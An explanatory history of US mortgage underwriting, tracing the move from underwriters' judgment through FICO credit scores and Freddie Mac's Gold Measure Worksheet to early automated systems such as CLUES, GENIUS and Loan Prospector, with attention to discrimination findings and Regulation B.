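# The shift from judgmental to automated mortgage underwriting and the changing role of loan officers

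## What did loan officers and underwriters decide before automation?

Mortgage underwriting is the step at which a lender decides whether the risk of a home loan is acceptable. In the United States, people did most of this work by hand until the 1990s. An underwriter read the applicant's file, compared it with written guidelines, and approved or declined the loan. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each released software that used an application's data to make a recommendation. Fannie Mae's was Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's was Loan Prospector. By 2023 lenders were using the two companies' systems to underwrite about two-thirds of new American mortgages, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025).

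Automated underwriting raised questions about responsibility as well as accuracy, including who has to pay when a program approves a loan that later fails, and whether the people who handled the file regard the approval as theirs. The answers depend partly on what those people decided before the software arrived. Loan officers met borrowers and took applications, but they decided less than their job title suggests.

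### From interview to closing

*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) describes the mortgage application procedure around 1990. The researchers, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, had talked at length with lenders, underwriters and bank examiners. A buyer who had found a house chose a lender and filled in a standard form at the lender's office, by mail, by telephone, or at home with a mortgage broker. The loan officer or an intake clerk looked over the form and judged at once whether the loan had a chance of approval. If it had none, the lender could refuse it immediately. Examiners also worried about staff talking people out of applying, which left no denial on record.

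Staff then verified the remaining applications. They confirmed the applicant's job with the employer and savings with the bank, and ordered a credit report. If the lender employed a loan processor, the processor did this work. An appraiser estimated the value of the house. Then an underwriter reviewed the whole file and approved the loan, declined it or asked for more information. If the loan was approved, the borrower signed the papers at the closing and the lender paid out the money. In most cases, the lender then sold the loan to an investor.

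Some lenders still worked this way at the end of the decade. *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination In America*, from the federal housing department (HUD), describes one of them, a mortgage company with 31 employees that made about $70 million of loans a year. Researchers spent two days there. Six "loan counselors" met customers and took applications, and four processors collected documents. One underwriter judged the applications for government-insured loans without software or credit scores, and an outside firm judged the rest. The counselors never told customers what the outcome would be. A file that failed more than one guideline went straight to the company's president, and the company denied nobody until both the underwriter and the president had reviewed the case. Counselors and processors earned a salary plus a commission of 0.1 percent of the loan, or $100 on a $100,000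 loan.

In *Q&A with a Loan Underwriter* (Peters, 2009), an anonymous underwriter remembered the same split from the borrower's side, saying that the borrower went to see a loan officer and a committee decided on the loan.

Mortgage loan officers mostly sold loans and assembled files. They could end an application at the first meeting, but someone else usually approved it. Loan officers in other consumer lending often had more authority. An *American Banker* article on loan officers who could set loan amounts themselves reported that one of them approved more than his or her peers at every level of credit quality. Few mortgage loan officers had that power, so automation cannot have taken it from most of them. However, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, describe "loan officers and originators" who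 before 1990 personally applied "knockout rules", fixed cutoffs that a loan had to meet, so at some lenders the officer did part of the underwriter's screening.

### The two ratios, and why every lender used them

Underwriters assessed applications on what Duke University (2021) calls the "three Cs": credit, capacity and collateral. Credit meant the applicant's record of paying debts. Underwriters relied on two ratios to judge capacity and collateral.

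The loan-to-value ratio is the loan amount divided by the value of the home. The debt-to-income ratio is the borrower's monthly debt payments, not total debt, divided by monthly income before tax. Underwriters also calculated a narrower version that counted only the housing payment. For example, a household borrowing $100,000 for a house appraised at $125,000 has a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent. If it earns $4,000 a month before tax and its mortgage payment, including taxes and insurance, is $1,040, housing takes 26 percent of its income. A car loan payment of $300 a month brings its debt-to-income ratio to 33.5 percent.

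That household would have had little trouble qualifying. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used guideline maximums of 28 percent of income for housing and 36 percent for all debts. If the loan exceeded 80 percent of the home's value, they wanted private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if the borrower defaults. The insurer's own underwriters reviewed much the same information again, and an applicant they turned down was very unlikely to get the mortgage.

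These numbers came from the buyers of loans, and most lenders intended to sell the loans they made. A sale gives the lender money to lend again. This matters most to mortgage companies, which take no deposits and which handled nearly half the applications that Munnell and colleagues studied. Avery, Bostic and colleagues point out in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* that a sale can also pass some or all of the credit risk to the buyer. But the lender still had reason to care about the quality of a loan it sold, because the buyer could return a loan that breached the lender's contractual promises and would stop buying from a lender whose loans kept failing.

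Banks that planned to keep a mortgage on their own books had no legal obligation to follow the two companies' guidelines, but they tended to do so anyway. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan quote a 1995 textbook by Dennis and Robertson that calls the guidelines "the core standards that most lenders attempt to follow" and recommends them even to lenders with no plans to sell their loans. One practical reason is that a bank that follows the guidelines can still sell the loan later. The Boston data are consistent with this. Munnell and colleagues tested whether some lenders were tougher than others and found that the tougher lenders made no measurable difference to their results, which they attributed to most lenders following the same guidelines.

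It is less clear whether the guidelines also led lenders to refuse good loans. Samuel Myers, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, tested the theory that lenders rejected applications they would otherwise have approved, for fear that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy the loans. Inside Mortgage Finance reported on his work and called the available evidence far from conclusive.

### Where judgment came in

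Suppose the same household also pays $200 a month on credit cards. Its debt-to-income ratio is now 38.5 percent, which is over the limit, but the underwriter could still approve the loan. Fannie Mae's guidelines allowed a higher ratio if the lender could document compensating factors, which are strengths that an underwriter may weigh against a weakness. These could include a large down payment, a habit of saving, a record of carrying high housing costs, or training likely to lead to higher pay. If the borrower had a poor credit record, the lender might accept favorable letters from creditors or evidence that the trouble came from circumstances that had since changed.

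Most borrowers had some blemish. Munnell and colleagues put the share without any at under 20 percent, and remarked that a computer could probably approve those. More than half of the applications in their sample exceeded the benchmark of 28 percent for the housing ratio or 36 percent for the total ratio. Lenders approved and sold some loans with housing ratios above 36 percent and total ratios above 44. The 36 percent "limit" therefore worked more like a bar above which someone had to use judgment.

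Underwriters could not easily explain how they did that thinking, so it is hard to reconstruct. The best-known description comes from the developers of an early automated system at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, whom Foote and colleagues quote. The developers wrote that underwriting was "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next". It took years to learn. Underwriters considered how a file's strengths and weaknesses bore on one another, rather than going through it step by step, in a process the developers called "intuitive rather than scientific". The developers had an interest in making the job sound difficult, since they had just built a system to do it. But they had also spent a long time trying to get underwriters to state their rules, and the account from a competitor's project is similar.

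That competitor was General Electric's mortgage insurance business, which underwrote about 2,000 applications a day at busy times. Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, describe a practice that had developed over many years "with high reliance on individual experience". The company published guidelines, but its staff recognized that a loan outside them could be a prudent risk. An application had about a hundred attributes, and the team estimated that these could combine in around 10<sup>24</sup> ways, far too many to list with the right answer for each. Underwriters were supposed to produce a "considered opinion", a conclusion with its reasons, while under constant pressure to spend less time on each file. The manual procedure at Countrywide sometimes took 40 minutes, according to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*.

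The guidelines allowed savings to offset a high debt ratio but did not specify how much savings was needed or how far over the limit the ratio could go. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, made a similar complaint in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. She granted that the old guidelines "had some real truth in them" but said they gave underwriters no way to weigh one factor against another, or to notice when several modest risks together undermined an otherwise sound application. Schnare was promoting Freddie Mac's statistical alternative, and underwriters would have answered that they weighed such factors all day. Both can be right, because underwriters made these trade-offs without a measured basis for them.

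In *Discriminating Risk*, a history of the American mortgage industry that draws on interviews about how lenders approve loans, Stuart (2003) goes further back and argues that lenders put their criteria together from rules of thumb and untested theories. A reviewer of the book, Mark Gottdiener, singled out Stuart's idea that the people making these decisions are always accountable to an audience. Around 1990 an underwriter's audiences included the loan committee, the insurer and the investor, and a file that could satisfy them was not necessarily the one least likely to default.

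### Why experience taught so little

Foote and colleagues argue that individual underwriters could seldom learn the right loan terms from seeing which loans went bad, because defaults are rare. Avery and colleagues report that 2.16 percent of nearly 425,000 mortgages made between 1975 and 1983 and bought by Freddie Mac had ended in foreclosure by the end of 1992.

| Loan-to-value ratio at the start | Share foreclosed by end of 1992 |
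|---|---|
| 10–70 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 71–80 percent | 1.11 percent |
| 81–90 percent | 2.74 percent |
| 91–95 percent | 6.20 percent |

An underwriter who approves 400 such loans in a year can expect about nine to end in foreclosure over the following decade or more, at the average rate. If the underwriter excused a high debt ratio on 40 of the 400 because the borrowers had good savings, fewer than one of those 40 would be expected to fail, which is too few to show whether the savings were a good enough reason. Missed payments are much more common than foreclosures and show up sooner, but many borrowers who fall behind catch up again, so missed payments are an imprecise guide to which loans will fail. The underwriter also can't observe whether the applicants who were declined would have repaid.

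Lenders as organizations did somewhat better. They had noticed that loans with small down payments performed badly, and the table supports this. General Electric's insurance business tracked its approved applications over time and analyzed the ones that failed. The evidence on the debt-to-income ratio is less clear. In Boston, a rise of 11 percentage points in that ratio raised an applicant's chance of denial by about a third. Yet Avery and colleagues, summarizing the research on defaults, report that the initial ratio is at best weakly related to default once other factors are held constant. The screening itself may explain some of that weakness, since lenders approved high-ratio borrowers mainly when they had other strengths, which researchers could not always observe. Even so, lenders had relied heavily on a ratio whose predictive value they had not established. Munnell and colleagues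 acknowledged that so little was known about which applicants repaid that they could model only what lenders did consider, not what they should have considered.

### Discretion and unequal treatment

Munnell and colleagues had set out to study race. A 1989 amendment to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required lenders to report every applicant's race and income and the outcome of the application. The first figures, for 1990, showed that lenders denied black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the figures left out credit histories, debt burdens and loan-to-value ratios (Boston Fed, 2020). So the Boston Fed asked 131 local lenders for 38 more facts about each application in a sample, and obtained 3,062 complete cases.

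The lenders' objection was partly right. Black and Hispanic applicants did have weaker credit records and smaller down payments on average, and allowing for such differences reduced the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. But even with the same finances and property as the white applicants, minority applicants would have faced a denial rate of 17 percent, compared with the actual white rate of 11 percent.

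Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with spotless files. Munnell and colleagues therefore attributed the unequal treatment to decisions on flawed files, where lenders seemed more willing to overlook a weakness if the applicant was white. Discretion let underwriters approve sound borrowers who failed a crude rule, but it also let them make such exceptions unevenly. It also made unequal treatment hard to detect. Most applications contained some flaw, so an examiner who reviewed a single denied file would nearly always find a plausible reason for the denial.

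Critics attacked the study at once. The Chicago Fed (1995) re-examined the question and called the work the first rigorous study of discrimination in the approval decision. But it noted challenges to the reliability of the data and to the statistical model, and treated the robustness of the result as unsettled. The model classified 89 percent of the applications correctly, but lenders approved about 85 percent of them, so predicting approval every time would have been nearly as accurate. However, the effect of race held up across dozens of alternative equations and appeared at both large and small lenders.

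Researchers cannot tell from a gap in final denials whose discretion produced it, as the small lender in the HUD case study illustrates. Its staff firmly believed that their process was color-blind, and the visiting researchers expected the figures to confirm this. The company denied 28 percent of black applicants and 10 percent of white ones, a ratio of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for the metropolitan area. The underwriter said she received no information about race. She also showed the researchers letters in which applicants explained old debts, and she answered "Mainly the minorities" when they asked who had sent the handwritten ones.

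HUD could not determine the cause. The company's minority applicants may have been riskier, or its standards may have been harder for them to meet. The remaining possibility is that the loan counselors, who took pride in helping customers fix problems in their applications, found it easier to spend that time with white customers. White applicants' files would then have reached the underwriter in better shape, and the counselors would have influenced the outcome without approving or denying anyone.

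## How did credit scores replace personal judgment in consumer and mortgage lending?

Credit card issuers and car lenders scored applicants for decades while mortgage underwriters still read files by hand. A credit score is a number, computed from a person's credit records, that ranks the risk of missed payments. In July 1995, Freddie Mac urged mortgage lenders to use credit scores, which it presented as an aid to the underwriter's judgment. Lenders across the industry soon used the same scores to separate prime from subprime borrowers.

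### From cardboard to credit bureaus

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac ran Fair Isaac, an operations research firm that applied mathematics to the routine work of organizations. In the late 1950s, it began selling scorecards to finance companies, which made small consumer loans. According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), scorecards got their name because the early commercial ones were simple sheets of cardboard. The card gave points for the applicant's characteristics, and a clerk could add them up at the sales counter. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) reports that Fair Isaac custom-built each card from a single lender's records of who had defaulted.

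Data & Society's *What lenders see*, a summary of Poon's research, presents scoring as a way to automate a process rather than to predict how people will behave. The two descriptions are compatible, because a finance company wanted its clerks to treat many small applications the same way, and that was only worth doing if the points predicted repayment.

Avery and colleagues describe how an analyst builds a credit score. The analyst sorts a large set of old credit accounts into "bad" accounts, on which the borrower fell behind during some period, and "good" ones. Depending on the definition chosen, "bad" might mean a single payment 30 days late or only something more serious. The analyst then searches the files from before that period for facts that would have predicted which accounts went bad. Underwriters often help choose which facts to test, so some of their judgment was built into the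 scores.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 old accounts belonged to people who had already missed payments elsewhere, and that 300 of those went bad, compared with 700 of the other 9,000. The rates are 30 percent and about 8 percent, so an earlier missed payment deserves a heavy penalty. But people who have missed payments may also have more debt, and penalizing both facts at full strength would partly count the same risk twice. The analyst therefore estimates all the weights together. In a simple version, this is a linear regression:

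predicted risk = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Each x is a fact about the borrower, and each b is the weight that best fits the old accounts. The analyst then converts the result into points, usually so that a higher score means a lower risk. Good accounts generally score higher than bad ones, but the two groups overlap, so at any cutoff the lender will reject some people who would have paid and approve some who will not.

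An underwriter saw too few foreclosures to learn from, but an analyst with thousands of bad accounts could measure how much each weakness in an application mattered. A scoring formula built from those accounts described past borrowers, though, and model builders reported that accuracy declined over time. Credit files often left out rent and utility payments, which matter most for people who have borrowed little. The formula also couldn't make allowance for a recent illness, as an underwriter could.

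A custom scorecard covered one lender's customers, while the credit bureaus held records from many lenders. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat 2019) describes how independent businessmen started the first consumer bureaus to sell information about individuals to retailers, landlords and employers. Fair Isaac arranged for the three national bureaus, Equifax, Trans Union and TRW (later Experian), to produce similar scores from their files. The first modern version of the FICO score appeared in 1989, and any lender could buy a score. Scores now range from 300 to 850.

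The bureaus computed these scores without the applicant's income or occupation because, according to Poon, such data cost too much to collect and maintain. The FICO score covered only credit, one of the three Cs that mortgage underwriters weighed.

### What the law counted as judgment

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B implements the act. Its drafters had to address credit scoring in the mid-1970s, when it was still a fairly young science, according to the trade site BankersOnline. Age was a particular problem because it can help to predict repayment.

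They settled it by dividing all methods of evaluating applicants in two. In the 2011 text from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
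- Its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

A "judgmental system" is any other system for evaluating applicants. The distinction therefore depends on the evidence behind a rule, not on whether a person or a computer applies it. A computer that rejected every application with a debt-to-income ratio above 36 percent would legally be a judgmental system unless the rule met the four conditions.

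The regulation favored scoring in two ways. A lender with a qualifying scoring system could use age directly as a factor, as long as it did not count being 62 or older against an applicant. A lender with a judgmental system could consider age only to assess something else relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant close to retirement would have enough income. The regulators also wrote in their commentary that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait). This was relevant to the Boston findings, where unequal treatment seemed to arise when underwriters made exceptions. But the regulators warned that disparate treatment could return if staff used discretion alongside the score. Neutral factors in a formula could also face a legal challenge over their effects on a protected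 group.

Regulation B did less for the FICO score than for custom scorecards. Its definition of a statistically sound system does not cover bureau scores because they leave out age, as BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* points out. The regulation made statistical evidence the legal test of a sound system, but it gave mortgage lenders no strong reason to buy scores. It does bear on who answers for a program's decisions, because a lender that obtained a covered system from someone else still had to validate it on its own loans once it had enough of them. If the system failed, it no longer qualified as statistically sound for that lender.

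### Why mortgage lenders held back

Foote and colleagues report that many lenders doubted credit scores could predict mortgage default, because a mortgage is secured by a house. If the house is worth more than the loan, a borrower who loses a job can sell it, repay the lender and keep the difference, however badly he or she has handled credit cards. A credit card issuer has no such security and relies entirely on the borrower's ability and willingness to pay.

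Economists also had a theory in which credit history did not affect default. In the "frictionless option model", a borrower defaults if and only if the house's value has fallen far enough below the debt. Losing a job or falling ill has no effect either, because the model assumes that borrowers can get through a bad period with cheap unsecured loans.

Many real borrowers cannot do that. In later theories, borrowers therefore default only if they owe more than the house is worth and some event also cuts off the money for the payments. A large down payment makes the first condition less likely. A high credit score is a sign that the second is less likely, if it reflects a steady job or money in reserve. The debt-to-income ratio at the start of a loan predicts so little because a borrower who starts at 25 percent and one who starts at 40 percent are in much the same trouble if their income stops.

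There were also practical doubts about automating mortgage decisions. People short of money may pay the mortgage before other debts, so a formula fitted to consumer debts might misjudge how likely they were to repay a mortgage. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, quote a mortgage provider who thought that automation was most reliable for applicants who were clearly good or clearly bad, and that the "large gray area between" needed human judgment. This was a serious limitation because most applications had some flaw.

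### What the mortgage data showed

In the early 1990s, Freddie Mac began extensive research on how actual mortgages performed, Ann Schnare told American Banker. Its modelers found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

Little of this evidence was public until 1996, when Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve published figures from Freddie Mac and Equifax. The Freddie Mac figures covered loans it had bought in the first half of 1994 and counted foreclosures through the end of 1995. The table shows foreclosure rates relative to the rate for borrowers with high scores and loan-to-value ratios of 80 percent or less, which equals 1.

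| Loan-to-value ratio | Score below 621 | Score 621–660 | Score above 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent or less | 26.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 81 percent or more | 47.6 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

Credit history mattered even though a house secured the loan, as the foreclosure figures vary more with credit score than with down payment. Borrowers with low scores and substantial down payments went into foreclosure about eight times as often as borrowers with high scores and small down payments. Income made only a slight difference within each group.

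These loans were at most two years old, and most foreclosures happen later, so the table may understate the importance of the down payment. A down payment protects the lender most when house prices fall. Freddie Mac's analysts expected the relative pattern to hold as the loans aged. Freddie Mac was also promoting credit scores when it supplied the data, but the second set of figures, from Equifax, supports the same conclusion.

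Equifax's data, from three of the country's largest lenders, included 109,433 recent conventional fixed-rate mortgages that were up to date in September 1994. Equifax used its own mortgage score, and the researchers matched its bands to the FICO cutoffs. Over the next year, 4.4 percent of borrowers with low scores fell at least 30 days behind, compared with 0.2 percent of those with high scores. Borrowers with low scores had 1.5 percent of the loans but 17 percent of the delinquencies.

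Even so, more than 95 percent of low scorers stayed current or were less than 30 days late. And 61 percent of the borrowers who fell behind had high scores, because nearly everyone in the sample did. The score separated groups very well, but it could not identify which low scorers would miss a payment. Lenders had already approved all these borrowers, so the figures can't show how rejected applicants with the same scores would have done.

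### Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995

On July 11, 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's executive vice president for risk management, wrote to the companies that sold it loans and serviced them. He recommended three levels of review:

| FICO score | What the underwriter should do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A "basic" review |
| 620 to 660 | A more "comprehensive" review |
| Below 620 | A "cautious" review, with a particularly detailed look at all of the credit history |

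Stamper wrote that, unless there were extenuating circumstances, a score below 620 was "a strong indicator that the borrower does not show sufficient willingness to repay". Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs in October.

Before credit scores, underwriters read the credit report to find out whether there was a problem. With scores, they could look at the number first and then decide how closely to read the report. Underwriters still made the decision, and could approve a borrower with a score of 610 if the file contained a good explanation.

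Stamper also let high scores count in a borrower's favor. A score of 720 or more could be a compensating factor for a debt-to-income ratio "somewhat higher than our traditional guidelines", once the underwriter had confirmed that the borrower's credit reputation was excellent. An underwriter who wanted to approve the household with a ratio of 38.5 percent could now cite a score of 730 instead of its savings habits. But Stamper did not specify how much higher the ratio could be, so underwriters still had to use their judgment.

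His reference to "willingness" made the score sound like a finding about character. Poon similarly notes that a report Freddie Mac prepared for a Senate committee equated FICO scores with creditworthiness, a quality people had often treated as interchangeable with character. A bureau score, however, reflects how people with similar records have performed, and it changes as new payment records arrive. Two borrowers can both score 610, one because of a hospital stay and the other because of carelessness, and only someone who reads their files will know the reason for each score.

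### Three loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet

Freddie Mac put numbers on the trade-offs themselves in the Gold Measure Worksheet, a one-page scorecard for its Affordable Gold program, which served low- and moderate-income buyers. The worksheet drew on a statistical analysis of more than 7 million loans, according to American Banker's *Freddie unveils initiatives to help lenders in self help*. An underwriter added "risk units" for weaknesses and subtracted them for strengths. A total of 15 or less met Freddie Mac's standard if the file raised no other concerns, such as possible fraud. Foote and colleagues used the worksheet to evaluate three hypothetical loans, with the risk units here in brackets:

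| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| **Total** | **14** | **17** | **15** |

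Loan A is far over the old 36 percent guideline, and underwriters might have disagreed about whether a superb credit record made up for that. The worksheet replaces that judgment with a sum. The debts add 30 units and the credit score subtracts 16, so the loan passes with one unit to spare.

Loan B looks much safer by the old ratios. The borrower has modest debts, some savings and a fixed rate, and an underwriter could have accepted a letter explaining the weak credit record. On the worksheet, the credit score of 640 alone puts the loan over the limit. Foote and colleagues class it as too risky, but the rules that Avery and colleagues reproduce are more lenient. Freddie Mac would accept up to 18 units if the borrower took comprehensive homeownership education before and after the purchase. It would also accept between 16 and 25 units if the underwriter documented strengths that the worksheet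 had not counted. An underwriter could therefore still approve Loan B, but would need a specific reason.

The borrower on Loan C makes almost no down payment, would spend half of their income on debts, and has chosen an adjustable rate, so the payments can rise. Schnare had complained that underwriters could not measure such combinations of risks under the old guidelines. For Loan C, the risks add up to 37 units, and the credit score and savings take off 22, which leaves exactly 15. With only two or three months of savings, the total would be 21, and the underwriter would have to document something else in the borrower's favor.

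The worksheet could also give very different scores to loans that an underwriter would probably consider similar. If Loan C's debt-to-income ratio rose just above 50.5 percent, that item would add 30 units instead of 18, raising the total to 27. Freddie Mac generally found loans with totals above 25 unacceptable without sufficient compensating factors.

Foote and colleagues conclude that the worksheet weighted credit scores and equity heavily and the debt-to-income ratio lightly. But a very high ratio still counted heavily, since the 30 units for Loan A's ratio are the largest single item in the table. The bigger change was that a borrower could now offset a high ratio by a known amount. The difference between a credit score of 640 and one above 790 was 33 units, slightly more than the penalty for Loan A's ratio.

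Records from MGIC, a mortgage insurer, support the emphasis on credit. Avery and colleagues report that, among loans from affordable lending programs that MGIC insured in 1992 and 1993, borrowers with adverse credit histories had four times the delinquency rate of those with excellent ones. A debt-to-income ratio above the guideline raised the rate by only 60 percent, and having less than two months of savings raised it by 40 percent. Borrowers with no credit history, about whom credit bureaus had the least information, had the highest rate, eight times that of borrowers with excellent histories.

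Among Affordable Gold loans made in 1994, delinquency rose with the worksheet total. Loans above 25 units had 5.6 times the delinquency rate of a comparison group of traditionally underwritten mortgages. Loans between 16 and 25 units had 1.4 times the comparison group's rate, and loans below 16 had 0.6 times. Freddie Mac described the worksheet as a complement to underwriters' judgment, but when it later tested the two against each other, the worksheet performed much better.

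### How one score became the common measure

Freddie Mac could have summarized credit files in another way, for example by buying the raw data from the bureaus and working out its own weights. Poon's history explains why a commercial score had advantages.

Fair Isaac had first planned a mortgage score computed from the merged credit reports that lenders used. Mortgage brokers assembled these reports from several bureaus and could alter items that a mortgage worker called mistaken. The brokers also earned a commission when the loan went through. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew this and would not accept a score based on reports that brokers could manipulate. A bureau's own score came already computed from files that the broker did not control. Poon thinks Freddie Mac's main objective was to get a score that brokers could not manipulate, although Freddie Mac did not explain its exact reasoning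 even to Fair Isaac. Part of her account comes from interviews with two former Fair Isaac specialists, who had their own view of the brokers.

The score also made loans easier to compare. Under the older rulebooks, lenders sorted loans into letter grades, but one lender's A− could be much like another's B. A FICO score meant nearly the same thing at every lender, apart from differences between the bureaus' files and changes over time. Investors could use it to compare loans without reading each one's file. Poon uses the term "market device" for a tool that, like the score, brings buyers and sellers to a shared valuation.

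Fannie Mae's later practice is good evidence for Poon's argument. After the secrecy of the FICO formula became a political issue, Fannie Mae removed the score from Desktop Underwriter's risk assessment and had the software use credit data directly. But lenders still had to submit FICO scores with their loans. Poon infers that investors needed the scores to compare Fannie Mae's loans with others, even when the scores played no part in the underwriting.

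Freddie Mac had meant 660 as a soft minimum, since other strengths could outweigh a lower score. Stamper had given it to underwriters as a cue to read applications more carefully. But it quickly became the benchmark for a prime borrower, and lenders that served people below it became known as subprime lenders.

Because credit scores graded risk finely, lenders could also use them to accept weaker borrowers and charge them more, instead of refusing them. In American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*, Ken Palla, who managed mortgage initiatives at Fair Isaac, described how lenders had first used scores to evaluate applications and now used them "across the entire life of a loan". Some lenders were considering pricing ordinary mortgages by risk, which Palla expected to raise fair-lending issues.

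## How did the automated underwriting systems work, and how did they spread?

Countrywide and General Electric developed their early automated underwriting systems by studying experienced underwriters and writing programs to reach the same answers. Freddie Mac's developers instead estimated risk from the records of old loans. A program that copied underwriters would repeat their habits, including their reliance on a debt-to-income ratio that predicted little, while one built from loan records could approve applications that most underwriters would have turned down.

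### Programs that copied underwriters

Countrywide began work in 1991 on CLUES, the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that Countrywide wanted more loans per employee and was not trying to change its lending standards. Countrywide had faced a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" during an earlier refinancing boom, when many homeowners replaced their mortgages with new ones.

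The developers of CLUES, Countrywide's underwriting program, observed the decisions of expert underwriters and wrote rules to match. A rule might be that a debt-to-income ratio of 40 percent is acceptable if the borrower has six months of mortgage payments in savings. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes how Countrywide used the program from February 1993. CLUES received selected information from the application, the credit report and the appraisal, then either approved the loan or sent it to an underwriter. If it approved the loan, Countrywide paid out the money without anyone reviewing the file again.

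Countrywide let its program, CLUES, approve loans but left every refusal to a person. American Banker reported that, under the original plan, an underwriter would receive each flagged file with suggestions for solving its problems, and an approval could take as little as 10 seconds. By early 1995, more than 300 branches were putting over 8,500 loans a month through CLUES. Stobie and Winner (1996) give a figure of 600 loans a day in *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide*.

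General Electric's mortgage insurance business wanted a program that could explain its decisions. Its staff considered a statistical score of the kind credit card issuers used. Golibersuch and colleagues, who built the program, thought a score would not allow for the mitigating circumstances common in home purchases and would give underwriters a number without a reason. A score also relied on past data, so it could not account for an expected change in the economy. But they doubted that rules alone would work, because experts find it hard to put their experience into words. So they designed their system, GENIUS, to learn from examples.

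GENIUS divided the decision into smaller questions and arranged them in a hierarchy. For a lower-level question about the borrower's assets, the program looked up a value for each relevant fact, such as the borrower's equity, the source of the funds and the number of monthly payments held in reserve. It combined these values and converted the result into an opinion of excellent, good, fair or poor. That opinion then served as one of the facts for a broader question about the applicant's history. At the top of the hierarchy, the program produced one of four recommendations: approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline.

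The values did not simply add up. GENIUS used a formula adapted from certainty theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence in expert systems. In the theory's standard version, two favorable facts worth 0.6 and 0.5 combine as follows:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The second fact adds only 0.2, because the first has already removed much of the doubt. The developers found that their version of the formula was good at imitating how underwriters combined different kinds of facts.

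To set the values, an expert underwriter filled a spreadsheet with sample cases and her opinion of each. She covered about 5 to 10 percent of the possible combinations for each question. An algorithm then searched for values that would reproduce her opinions, and she reviewed the cases where it failed. A committee of other experts checked the results before the team tested the whole system on past applications.

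The underwriter saw the recommendation on the first screen of the file, with the opinions that had led to it. For a poor opinion of the assets, the screen might list reasons such as inadequate equity or too little cash for the closing. The developers called this design a "glass box". The screen always showed some facts, such as a bankruptcy more than three years old, even if the borrower's credit was good overall. The underwriter still made the final decision, and could correct an error or add information and run the program again. Each file was run about 2.5 times on average.

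GE began using GENIUS in one pilot branch in December 1992 and had it in all 28 branches by June 1993. Over the next two years, GE's staff used it on about 800,000 applications. Underwriters agreed with nearly all of the program's approvals, which is good evidence that GE had copied their judgment accurately, but not that their judgment about the loans was right.

### Programs built from loan records

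PMI, another mortgage insurer, had been developing a statistical system called AURA (Automated Underwriting Risk Analysis) since the 1980s. It gave each loan a risk score between 1 and 100. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector was also statistical, and any lender could use it. Freddie Mac (2002) describes models that assessed credit, capacity and collateral from the past performance of similar loans.

The Gold Measure Worksheet applied the same principle on paper, but a computer could handle more complicated rules. On the worksheet, a very small down payment counted 13 units against the borrower, whether their credit was excellent or poor. A program could make the penalty depend on the credit record if the loan data showed that a small down payment and poor credit were especially risky together. Lenders in the 1994 pilot soon noticed that Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers with debt-to-income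 ratios well above the guidelines.

Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in June 1995. It did much the same job for lenders as Freddie Mac's system, but its early versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. This was probably because the two companies had different knowledge and goals. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan describe Freddie Mac as an early leader in analyzing loan performance, so it had new rules ready to automate. Fannie Mae's stated goals were to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and the processing time from eight weeks to five days (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997, *Desktop Underwriter*), and a program could help with both while applying the existing guidelines.

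For about two years, then, a borrower's chances could depend on which system the lender had chosen. Loan A, for example, just passed on Freddie Mac's worksheet despite debts above half of the borrower's income. A statistical system might well have accepted it, while a program based on the 36 percent guideline would probably have sent it to an underwriter.

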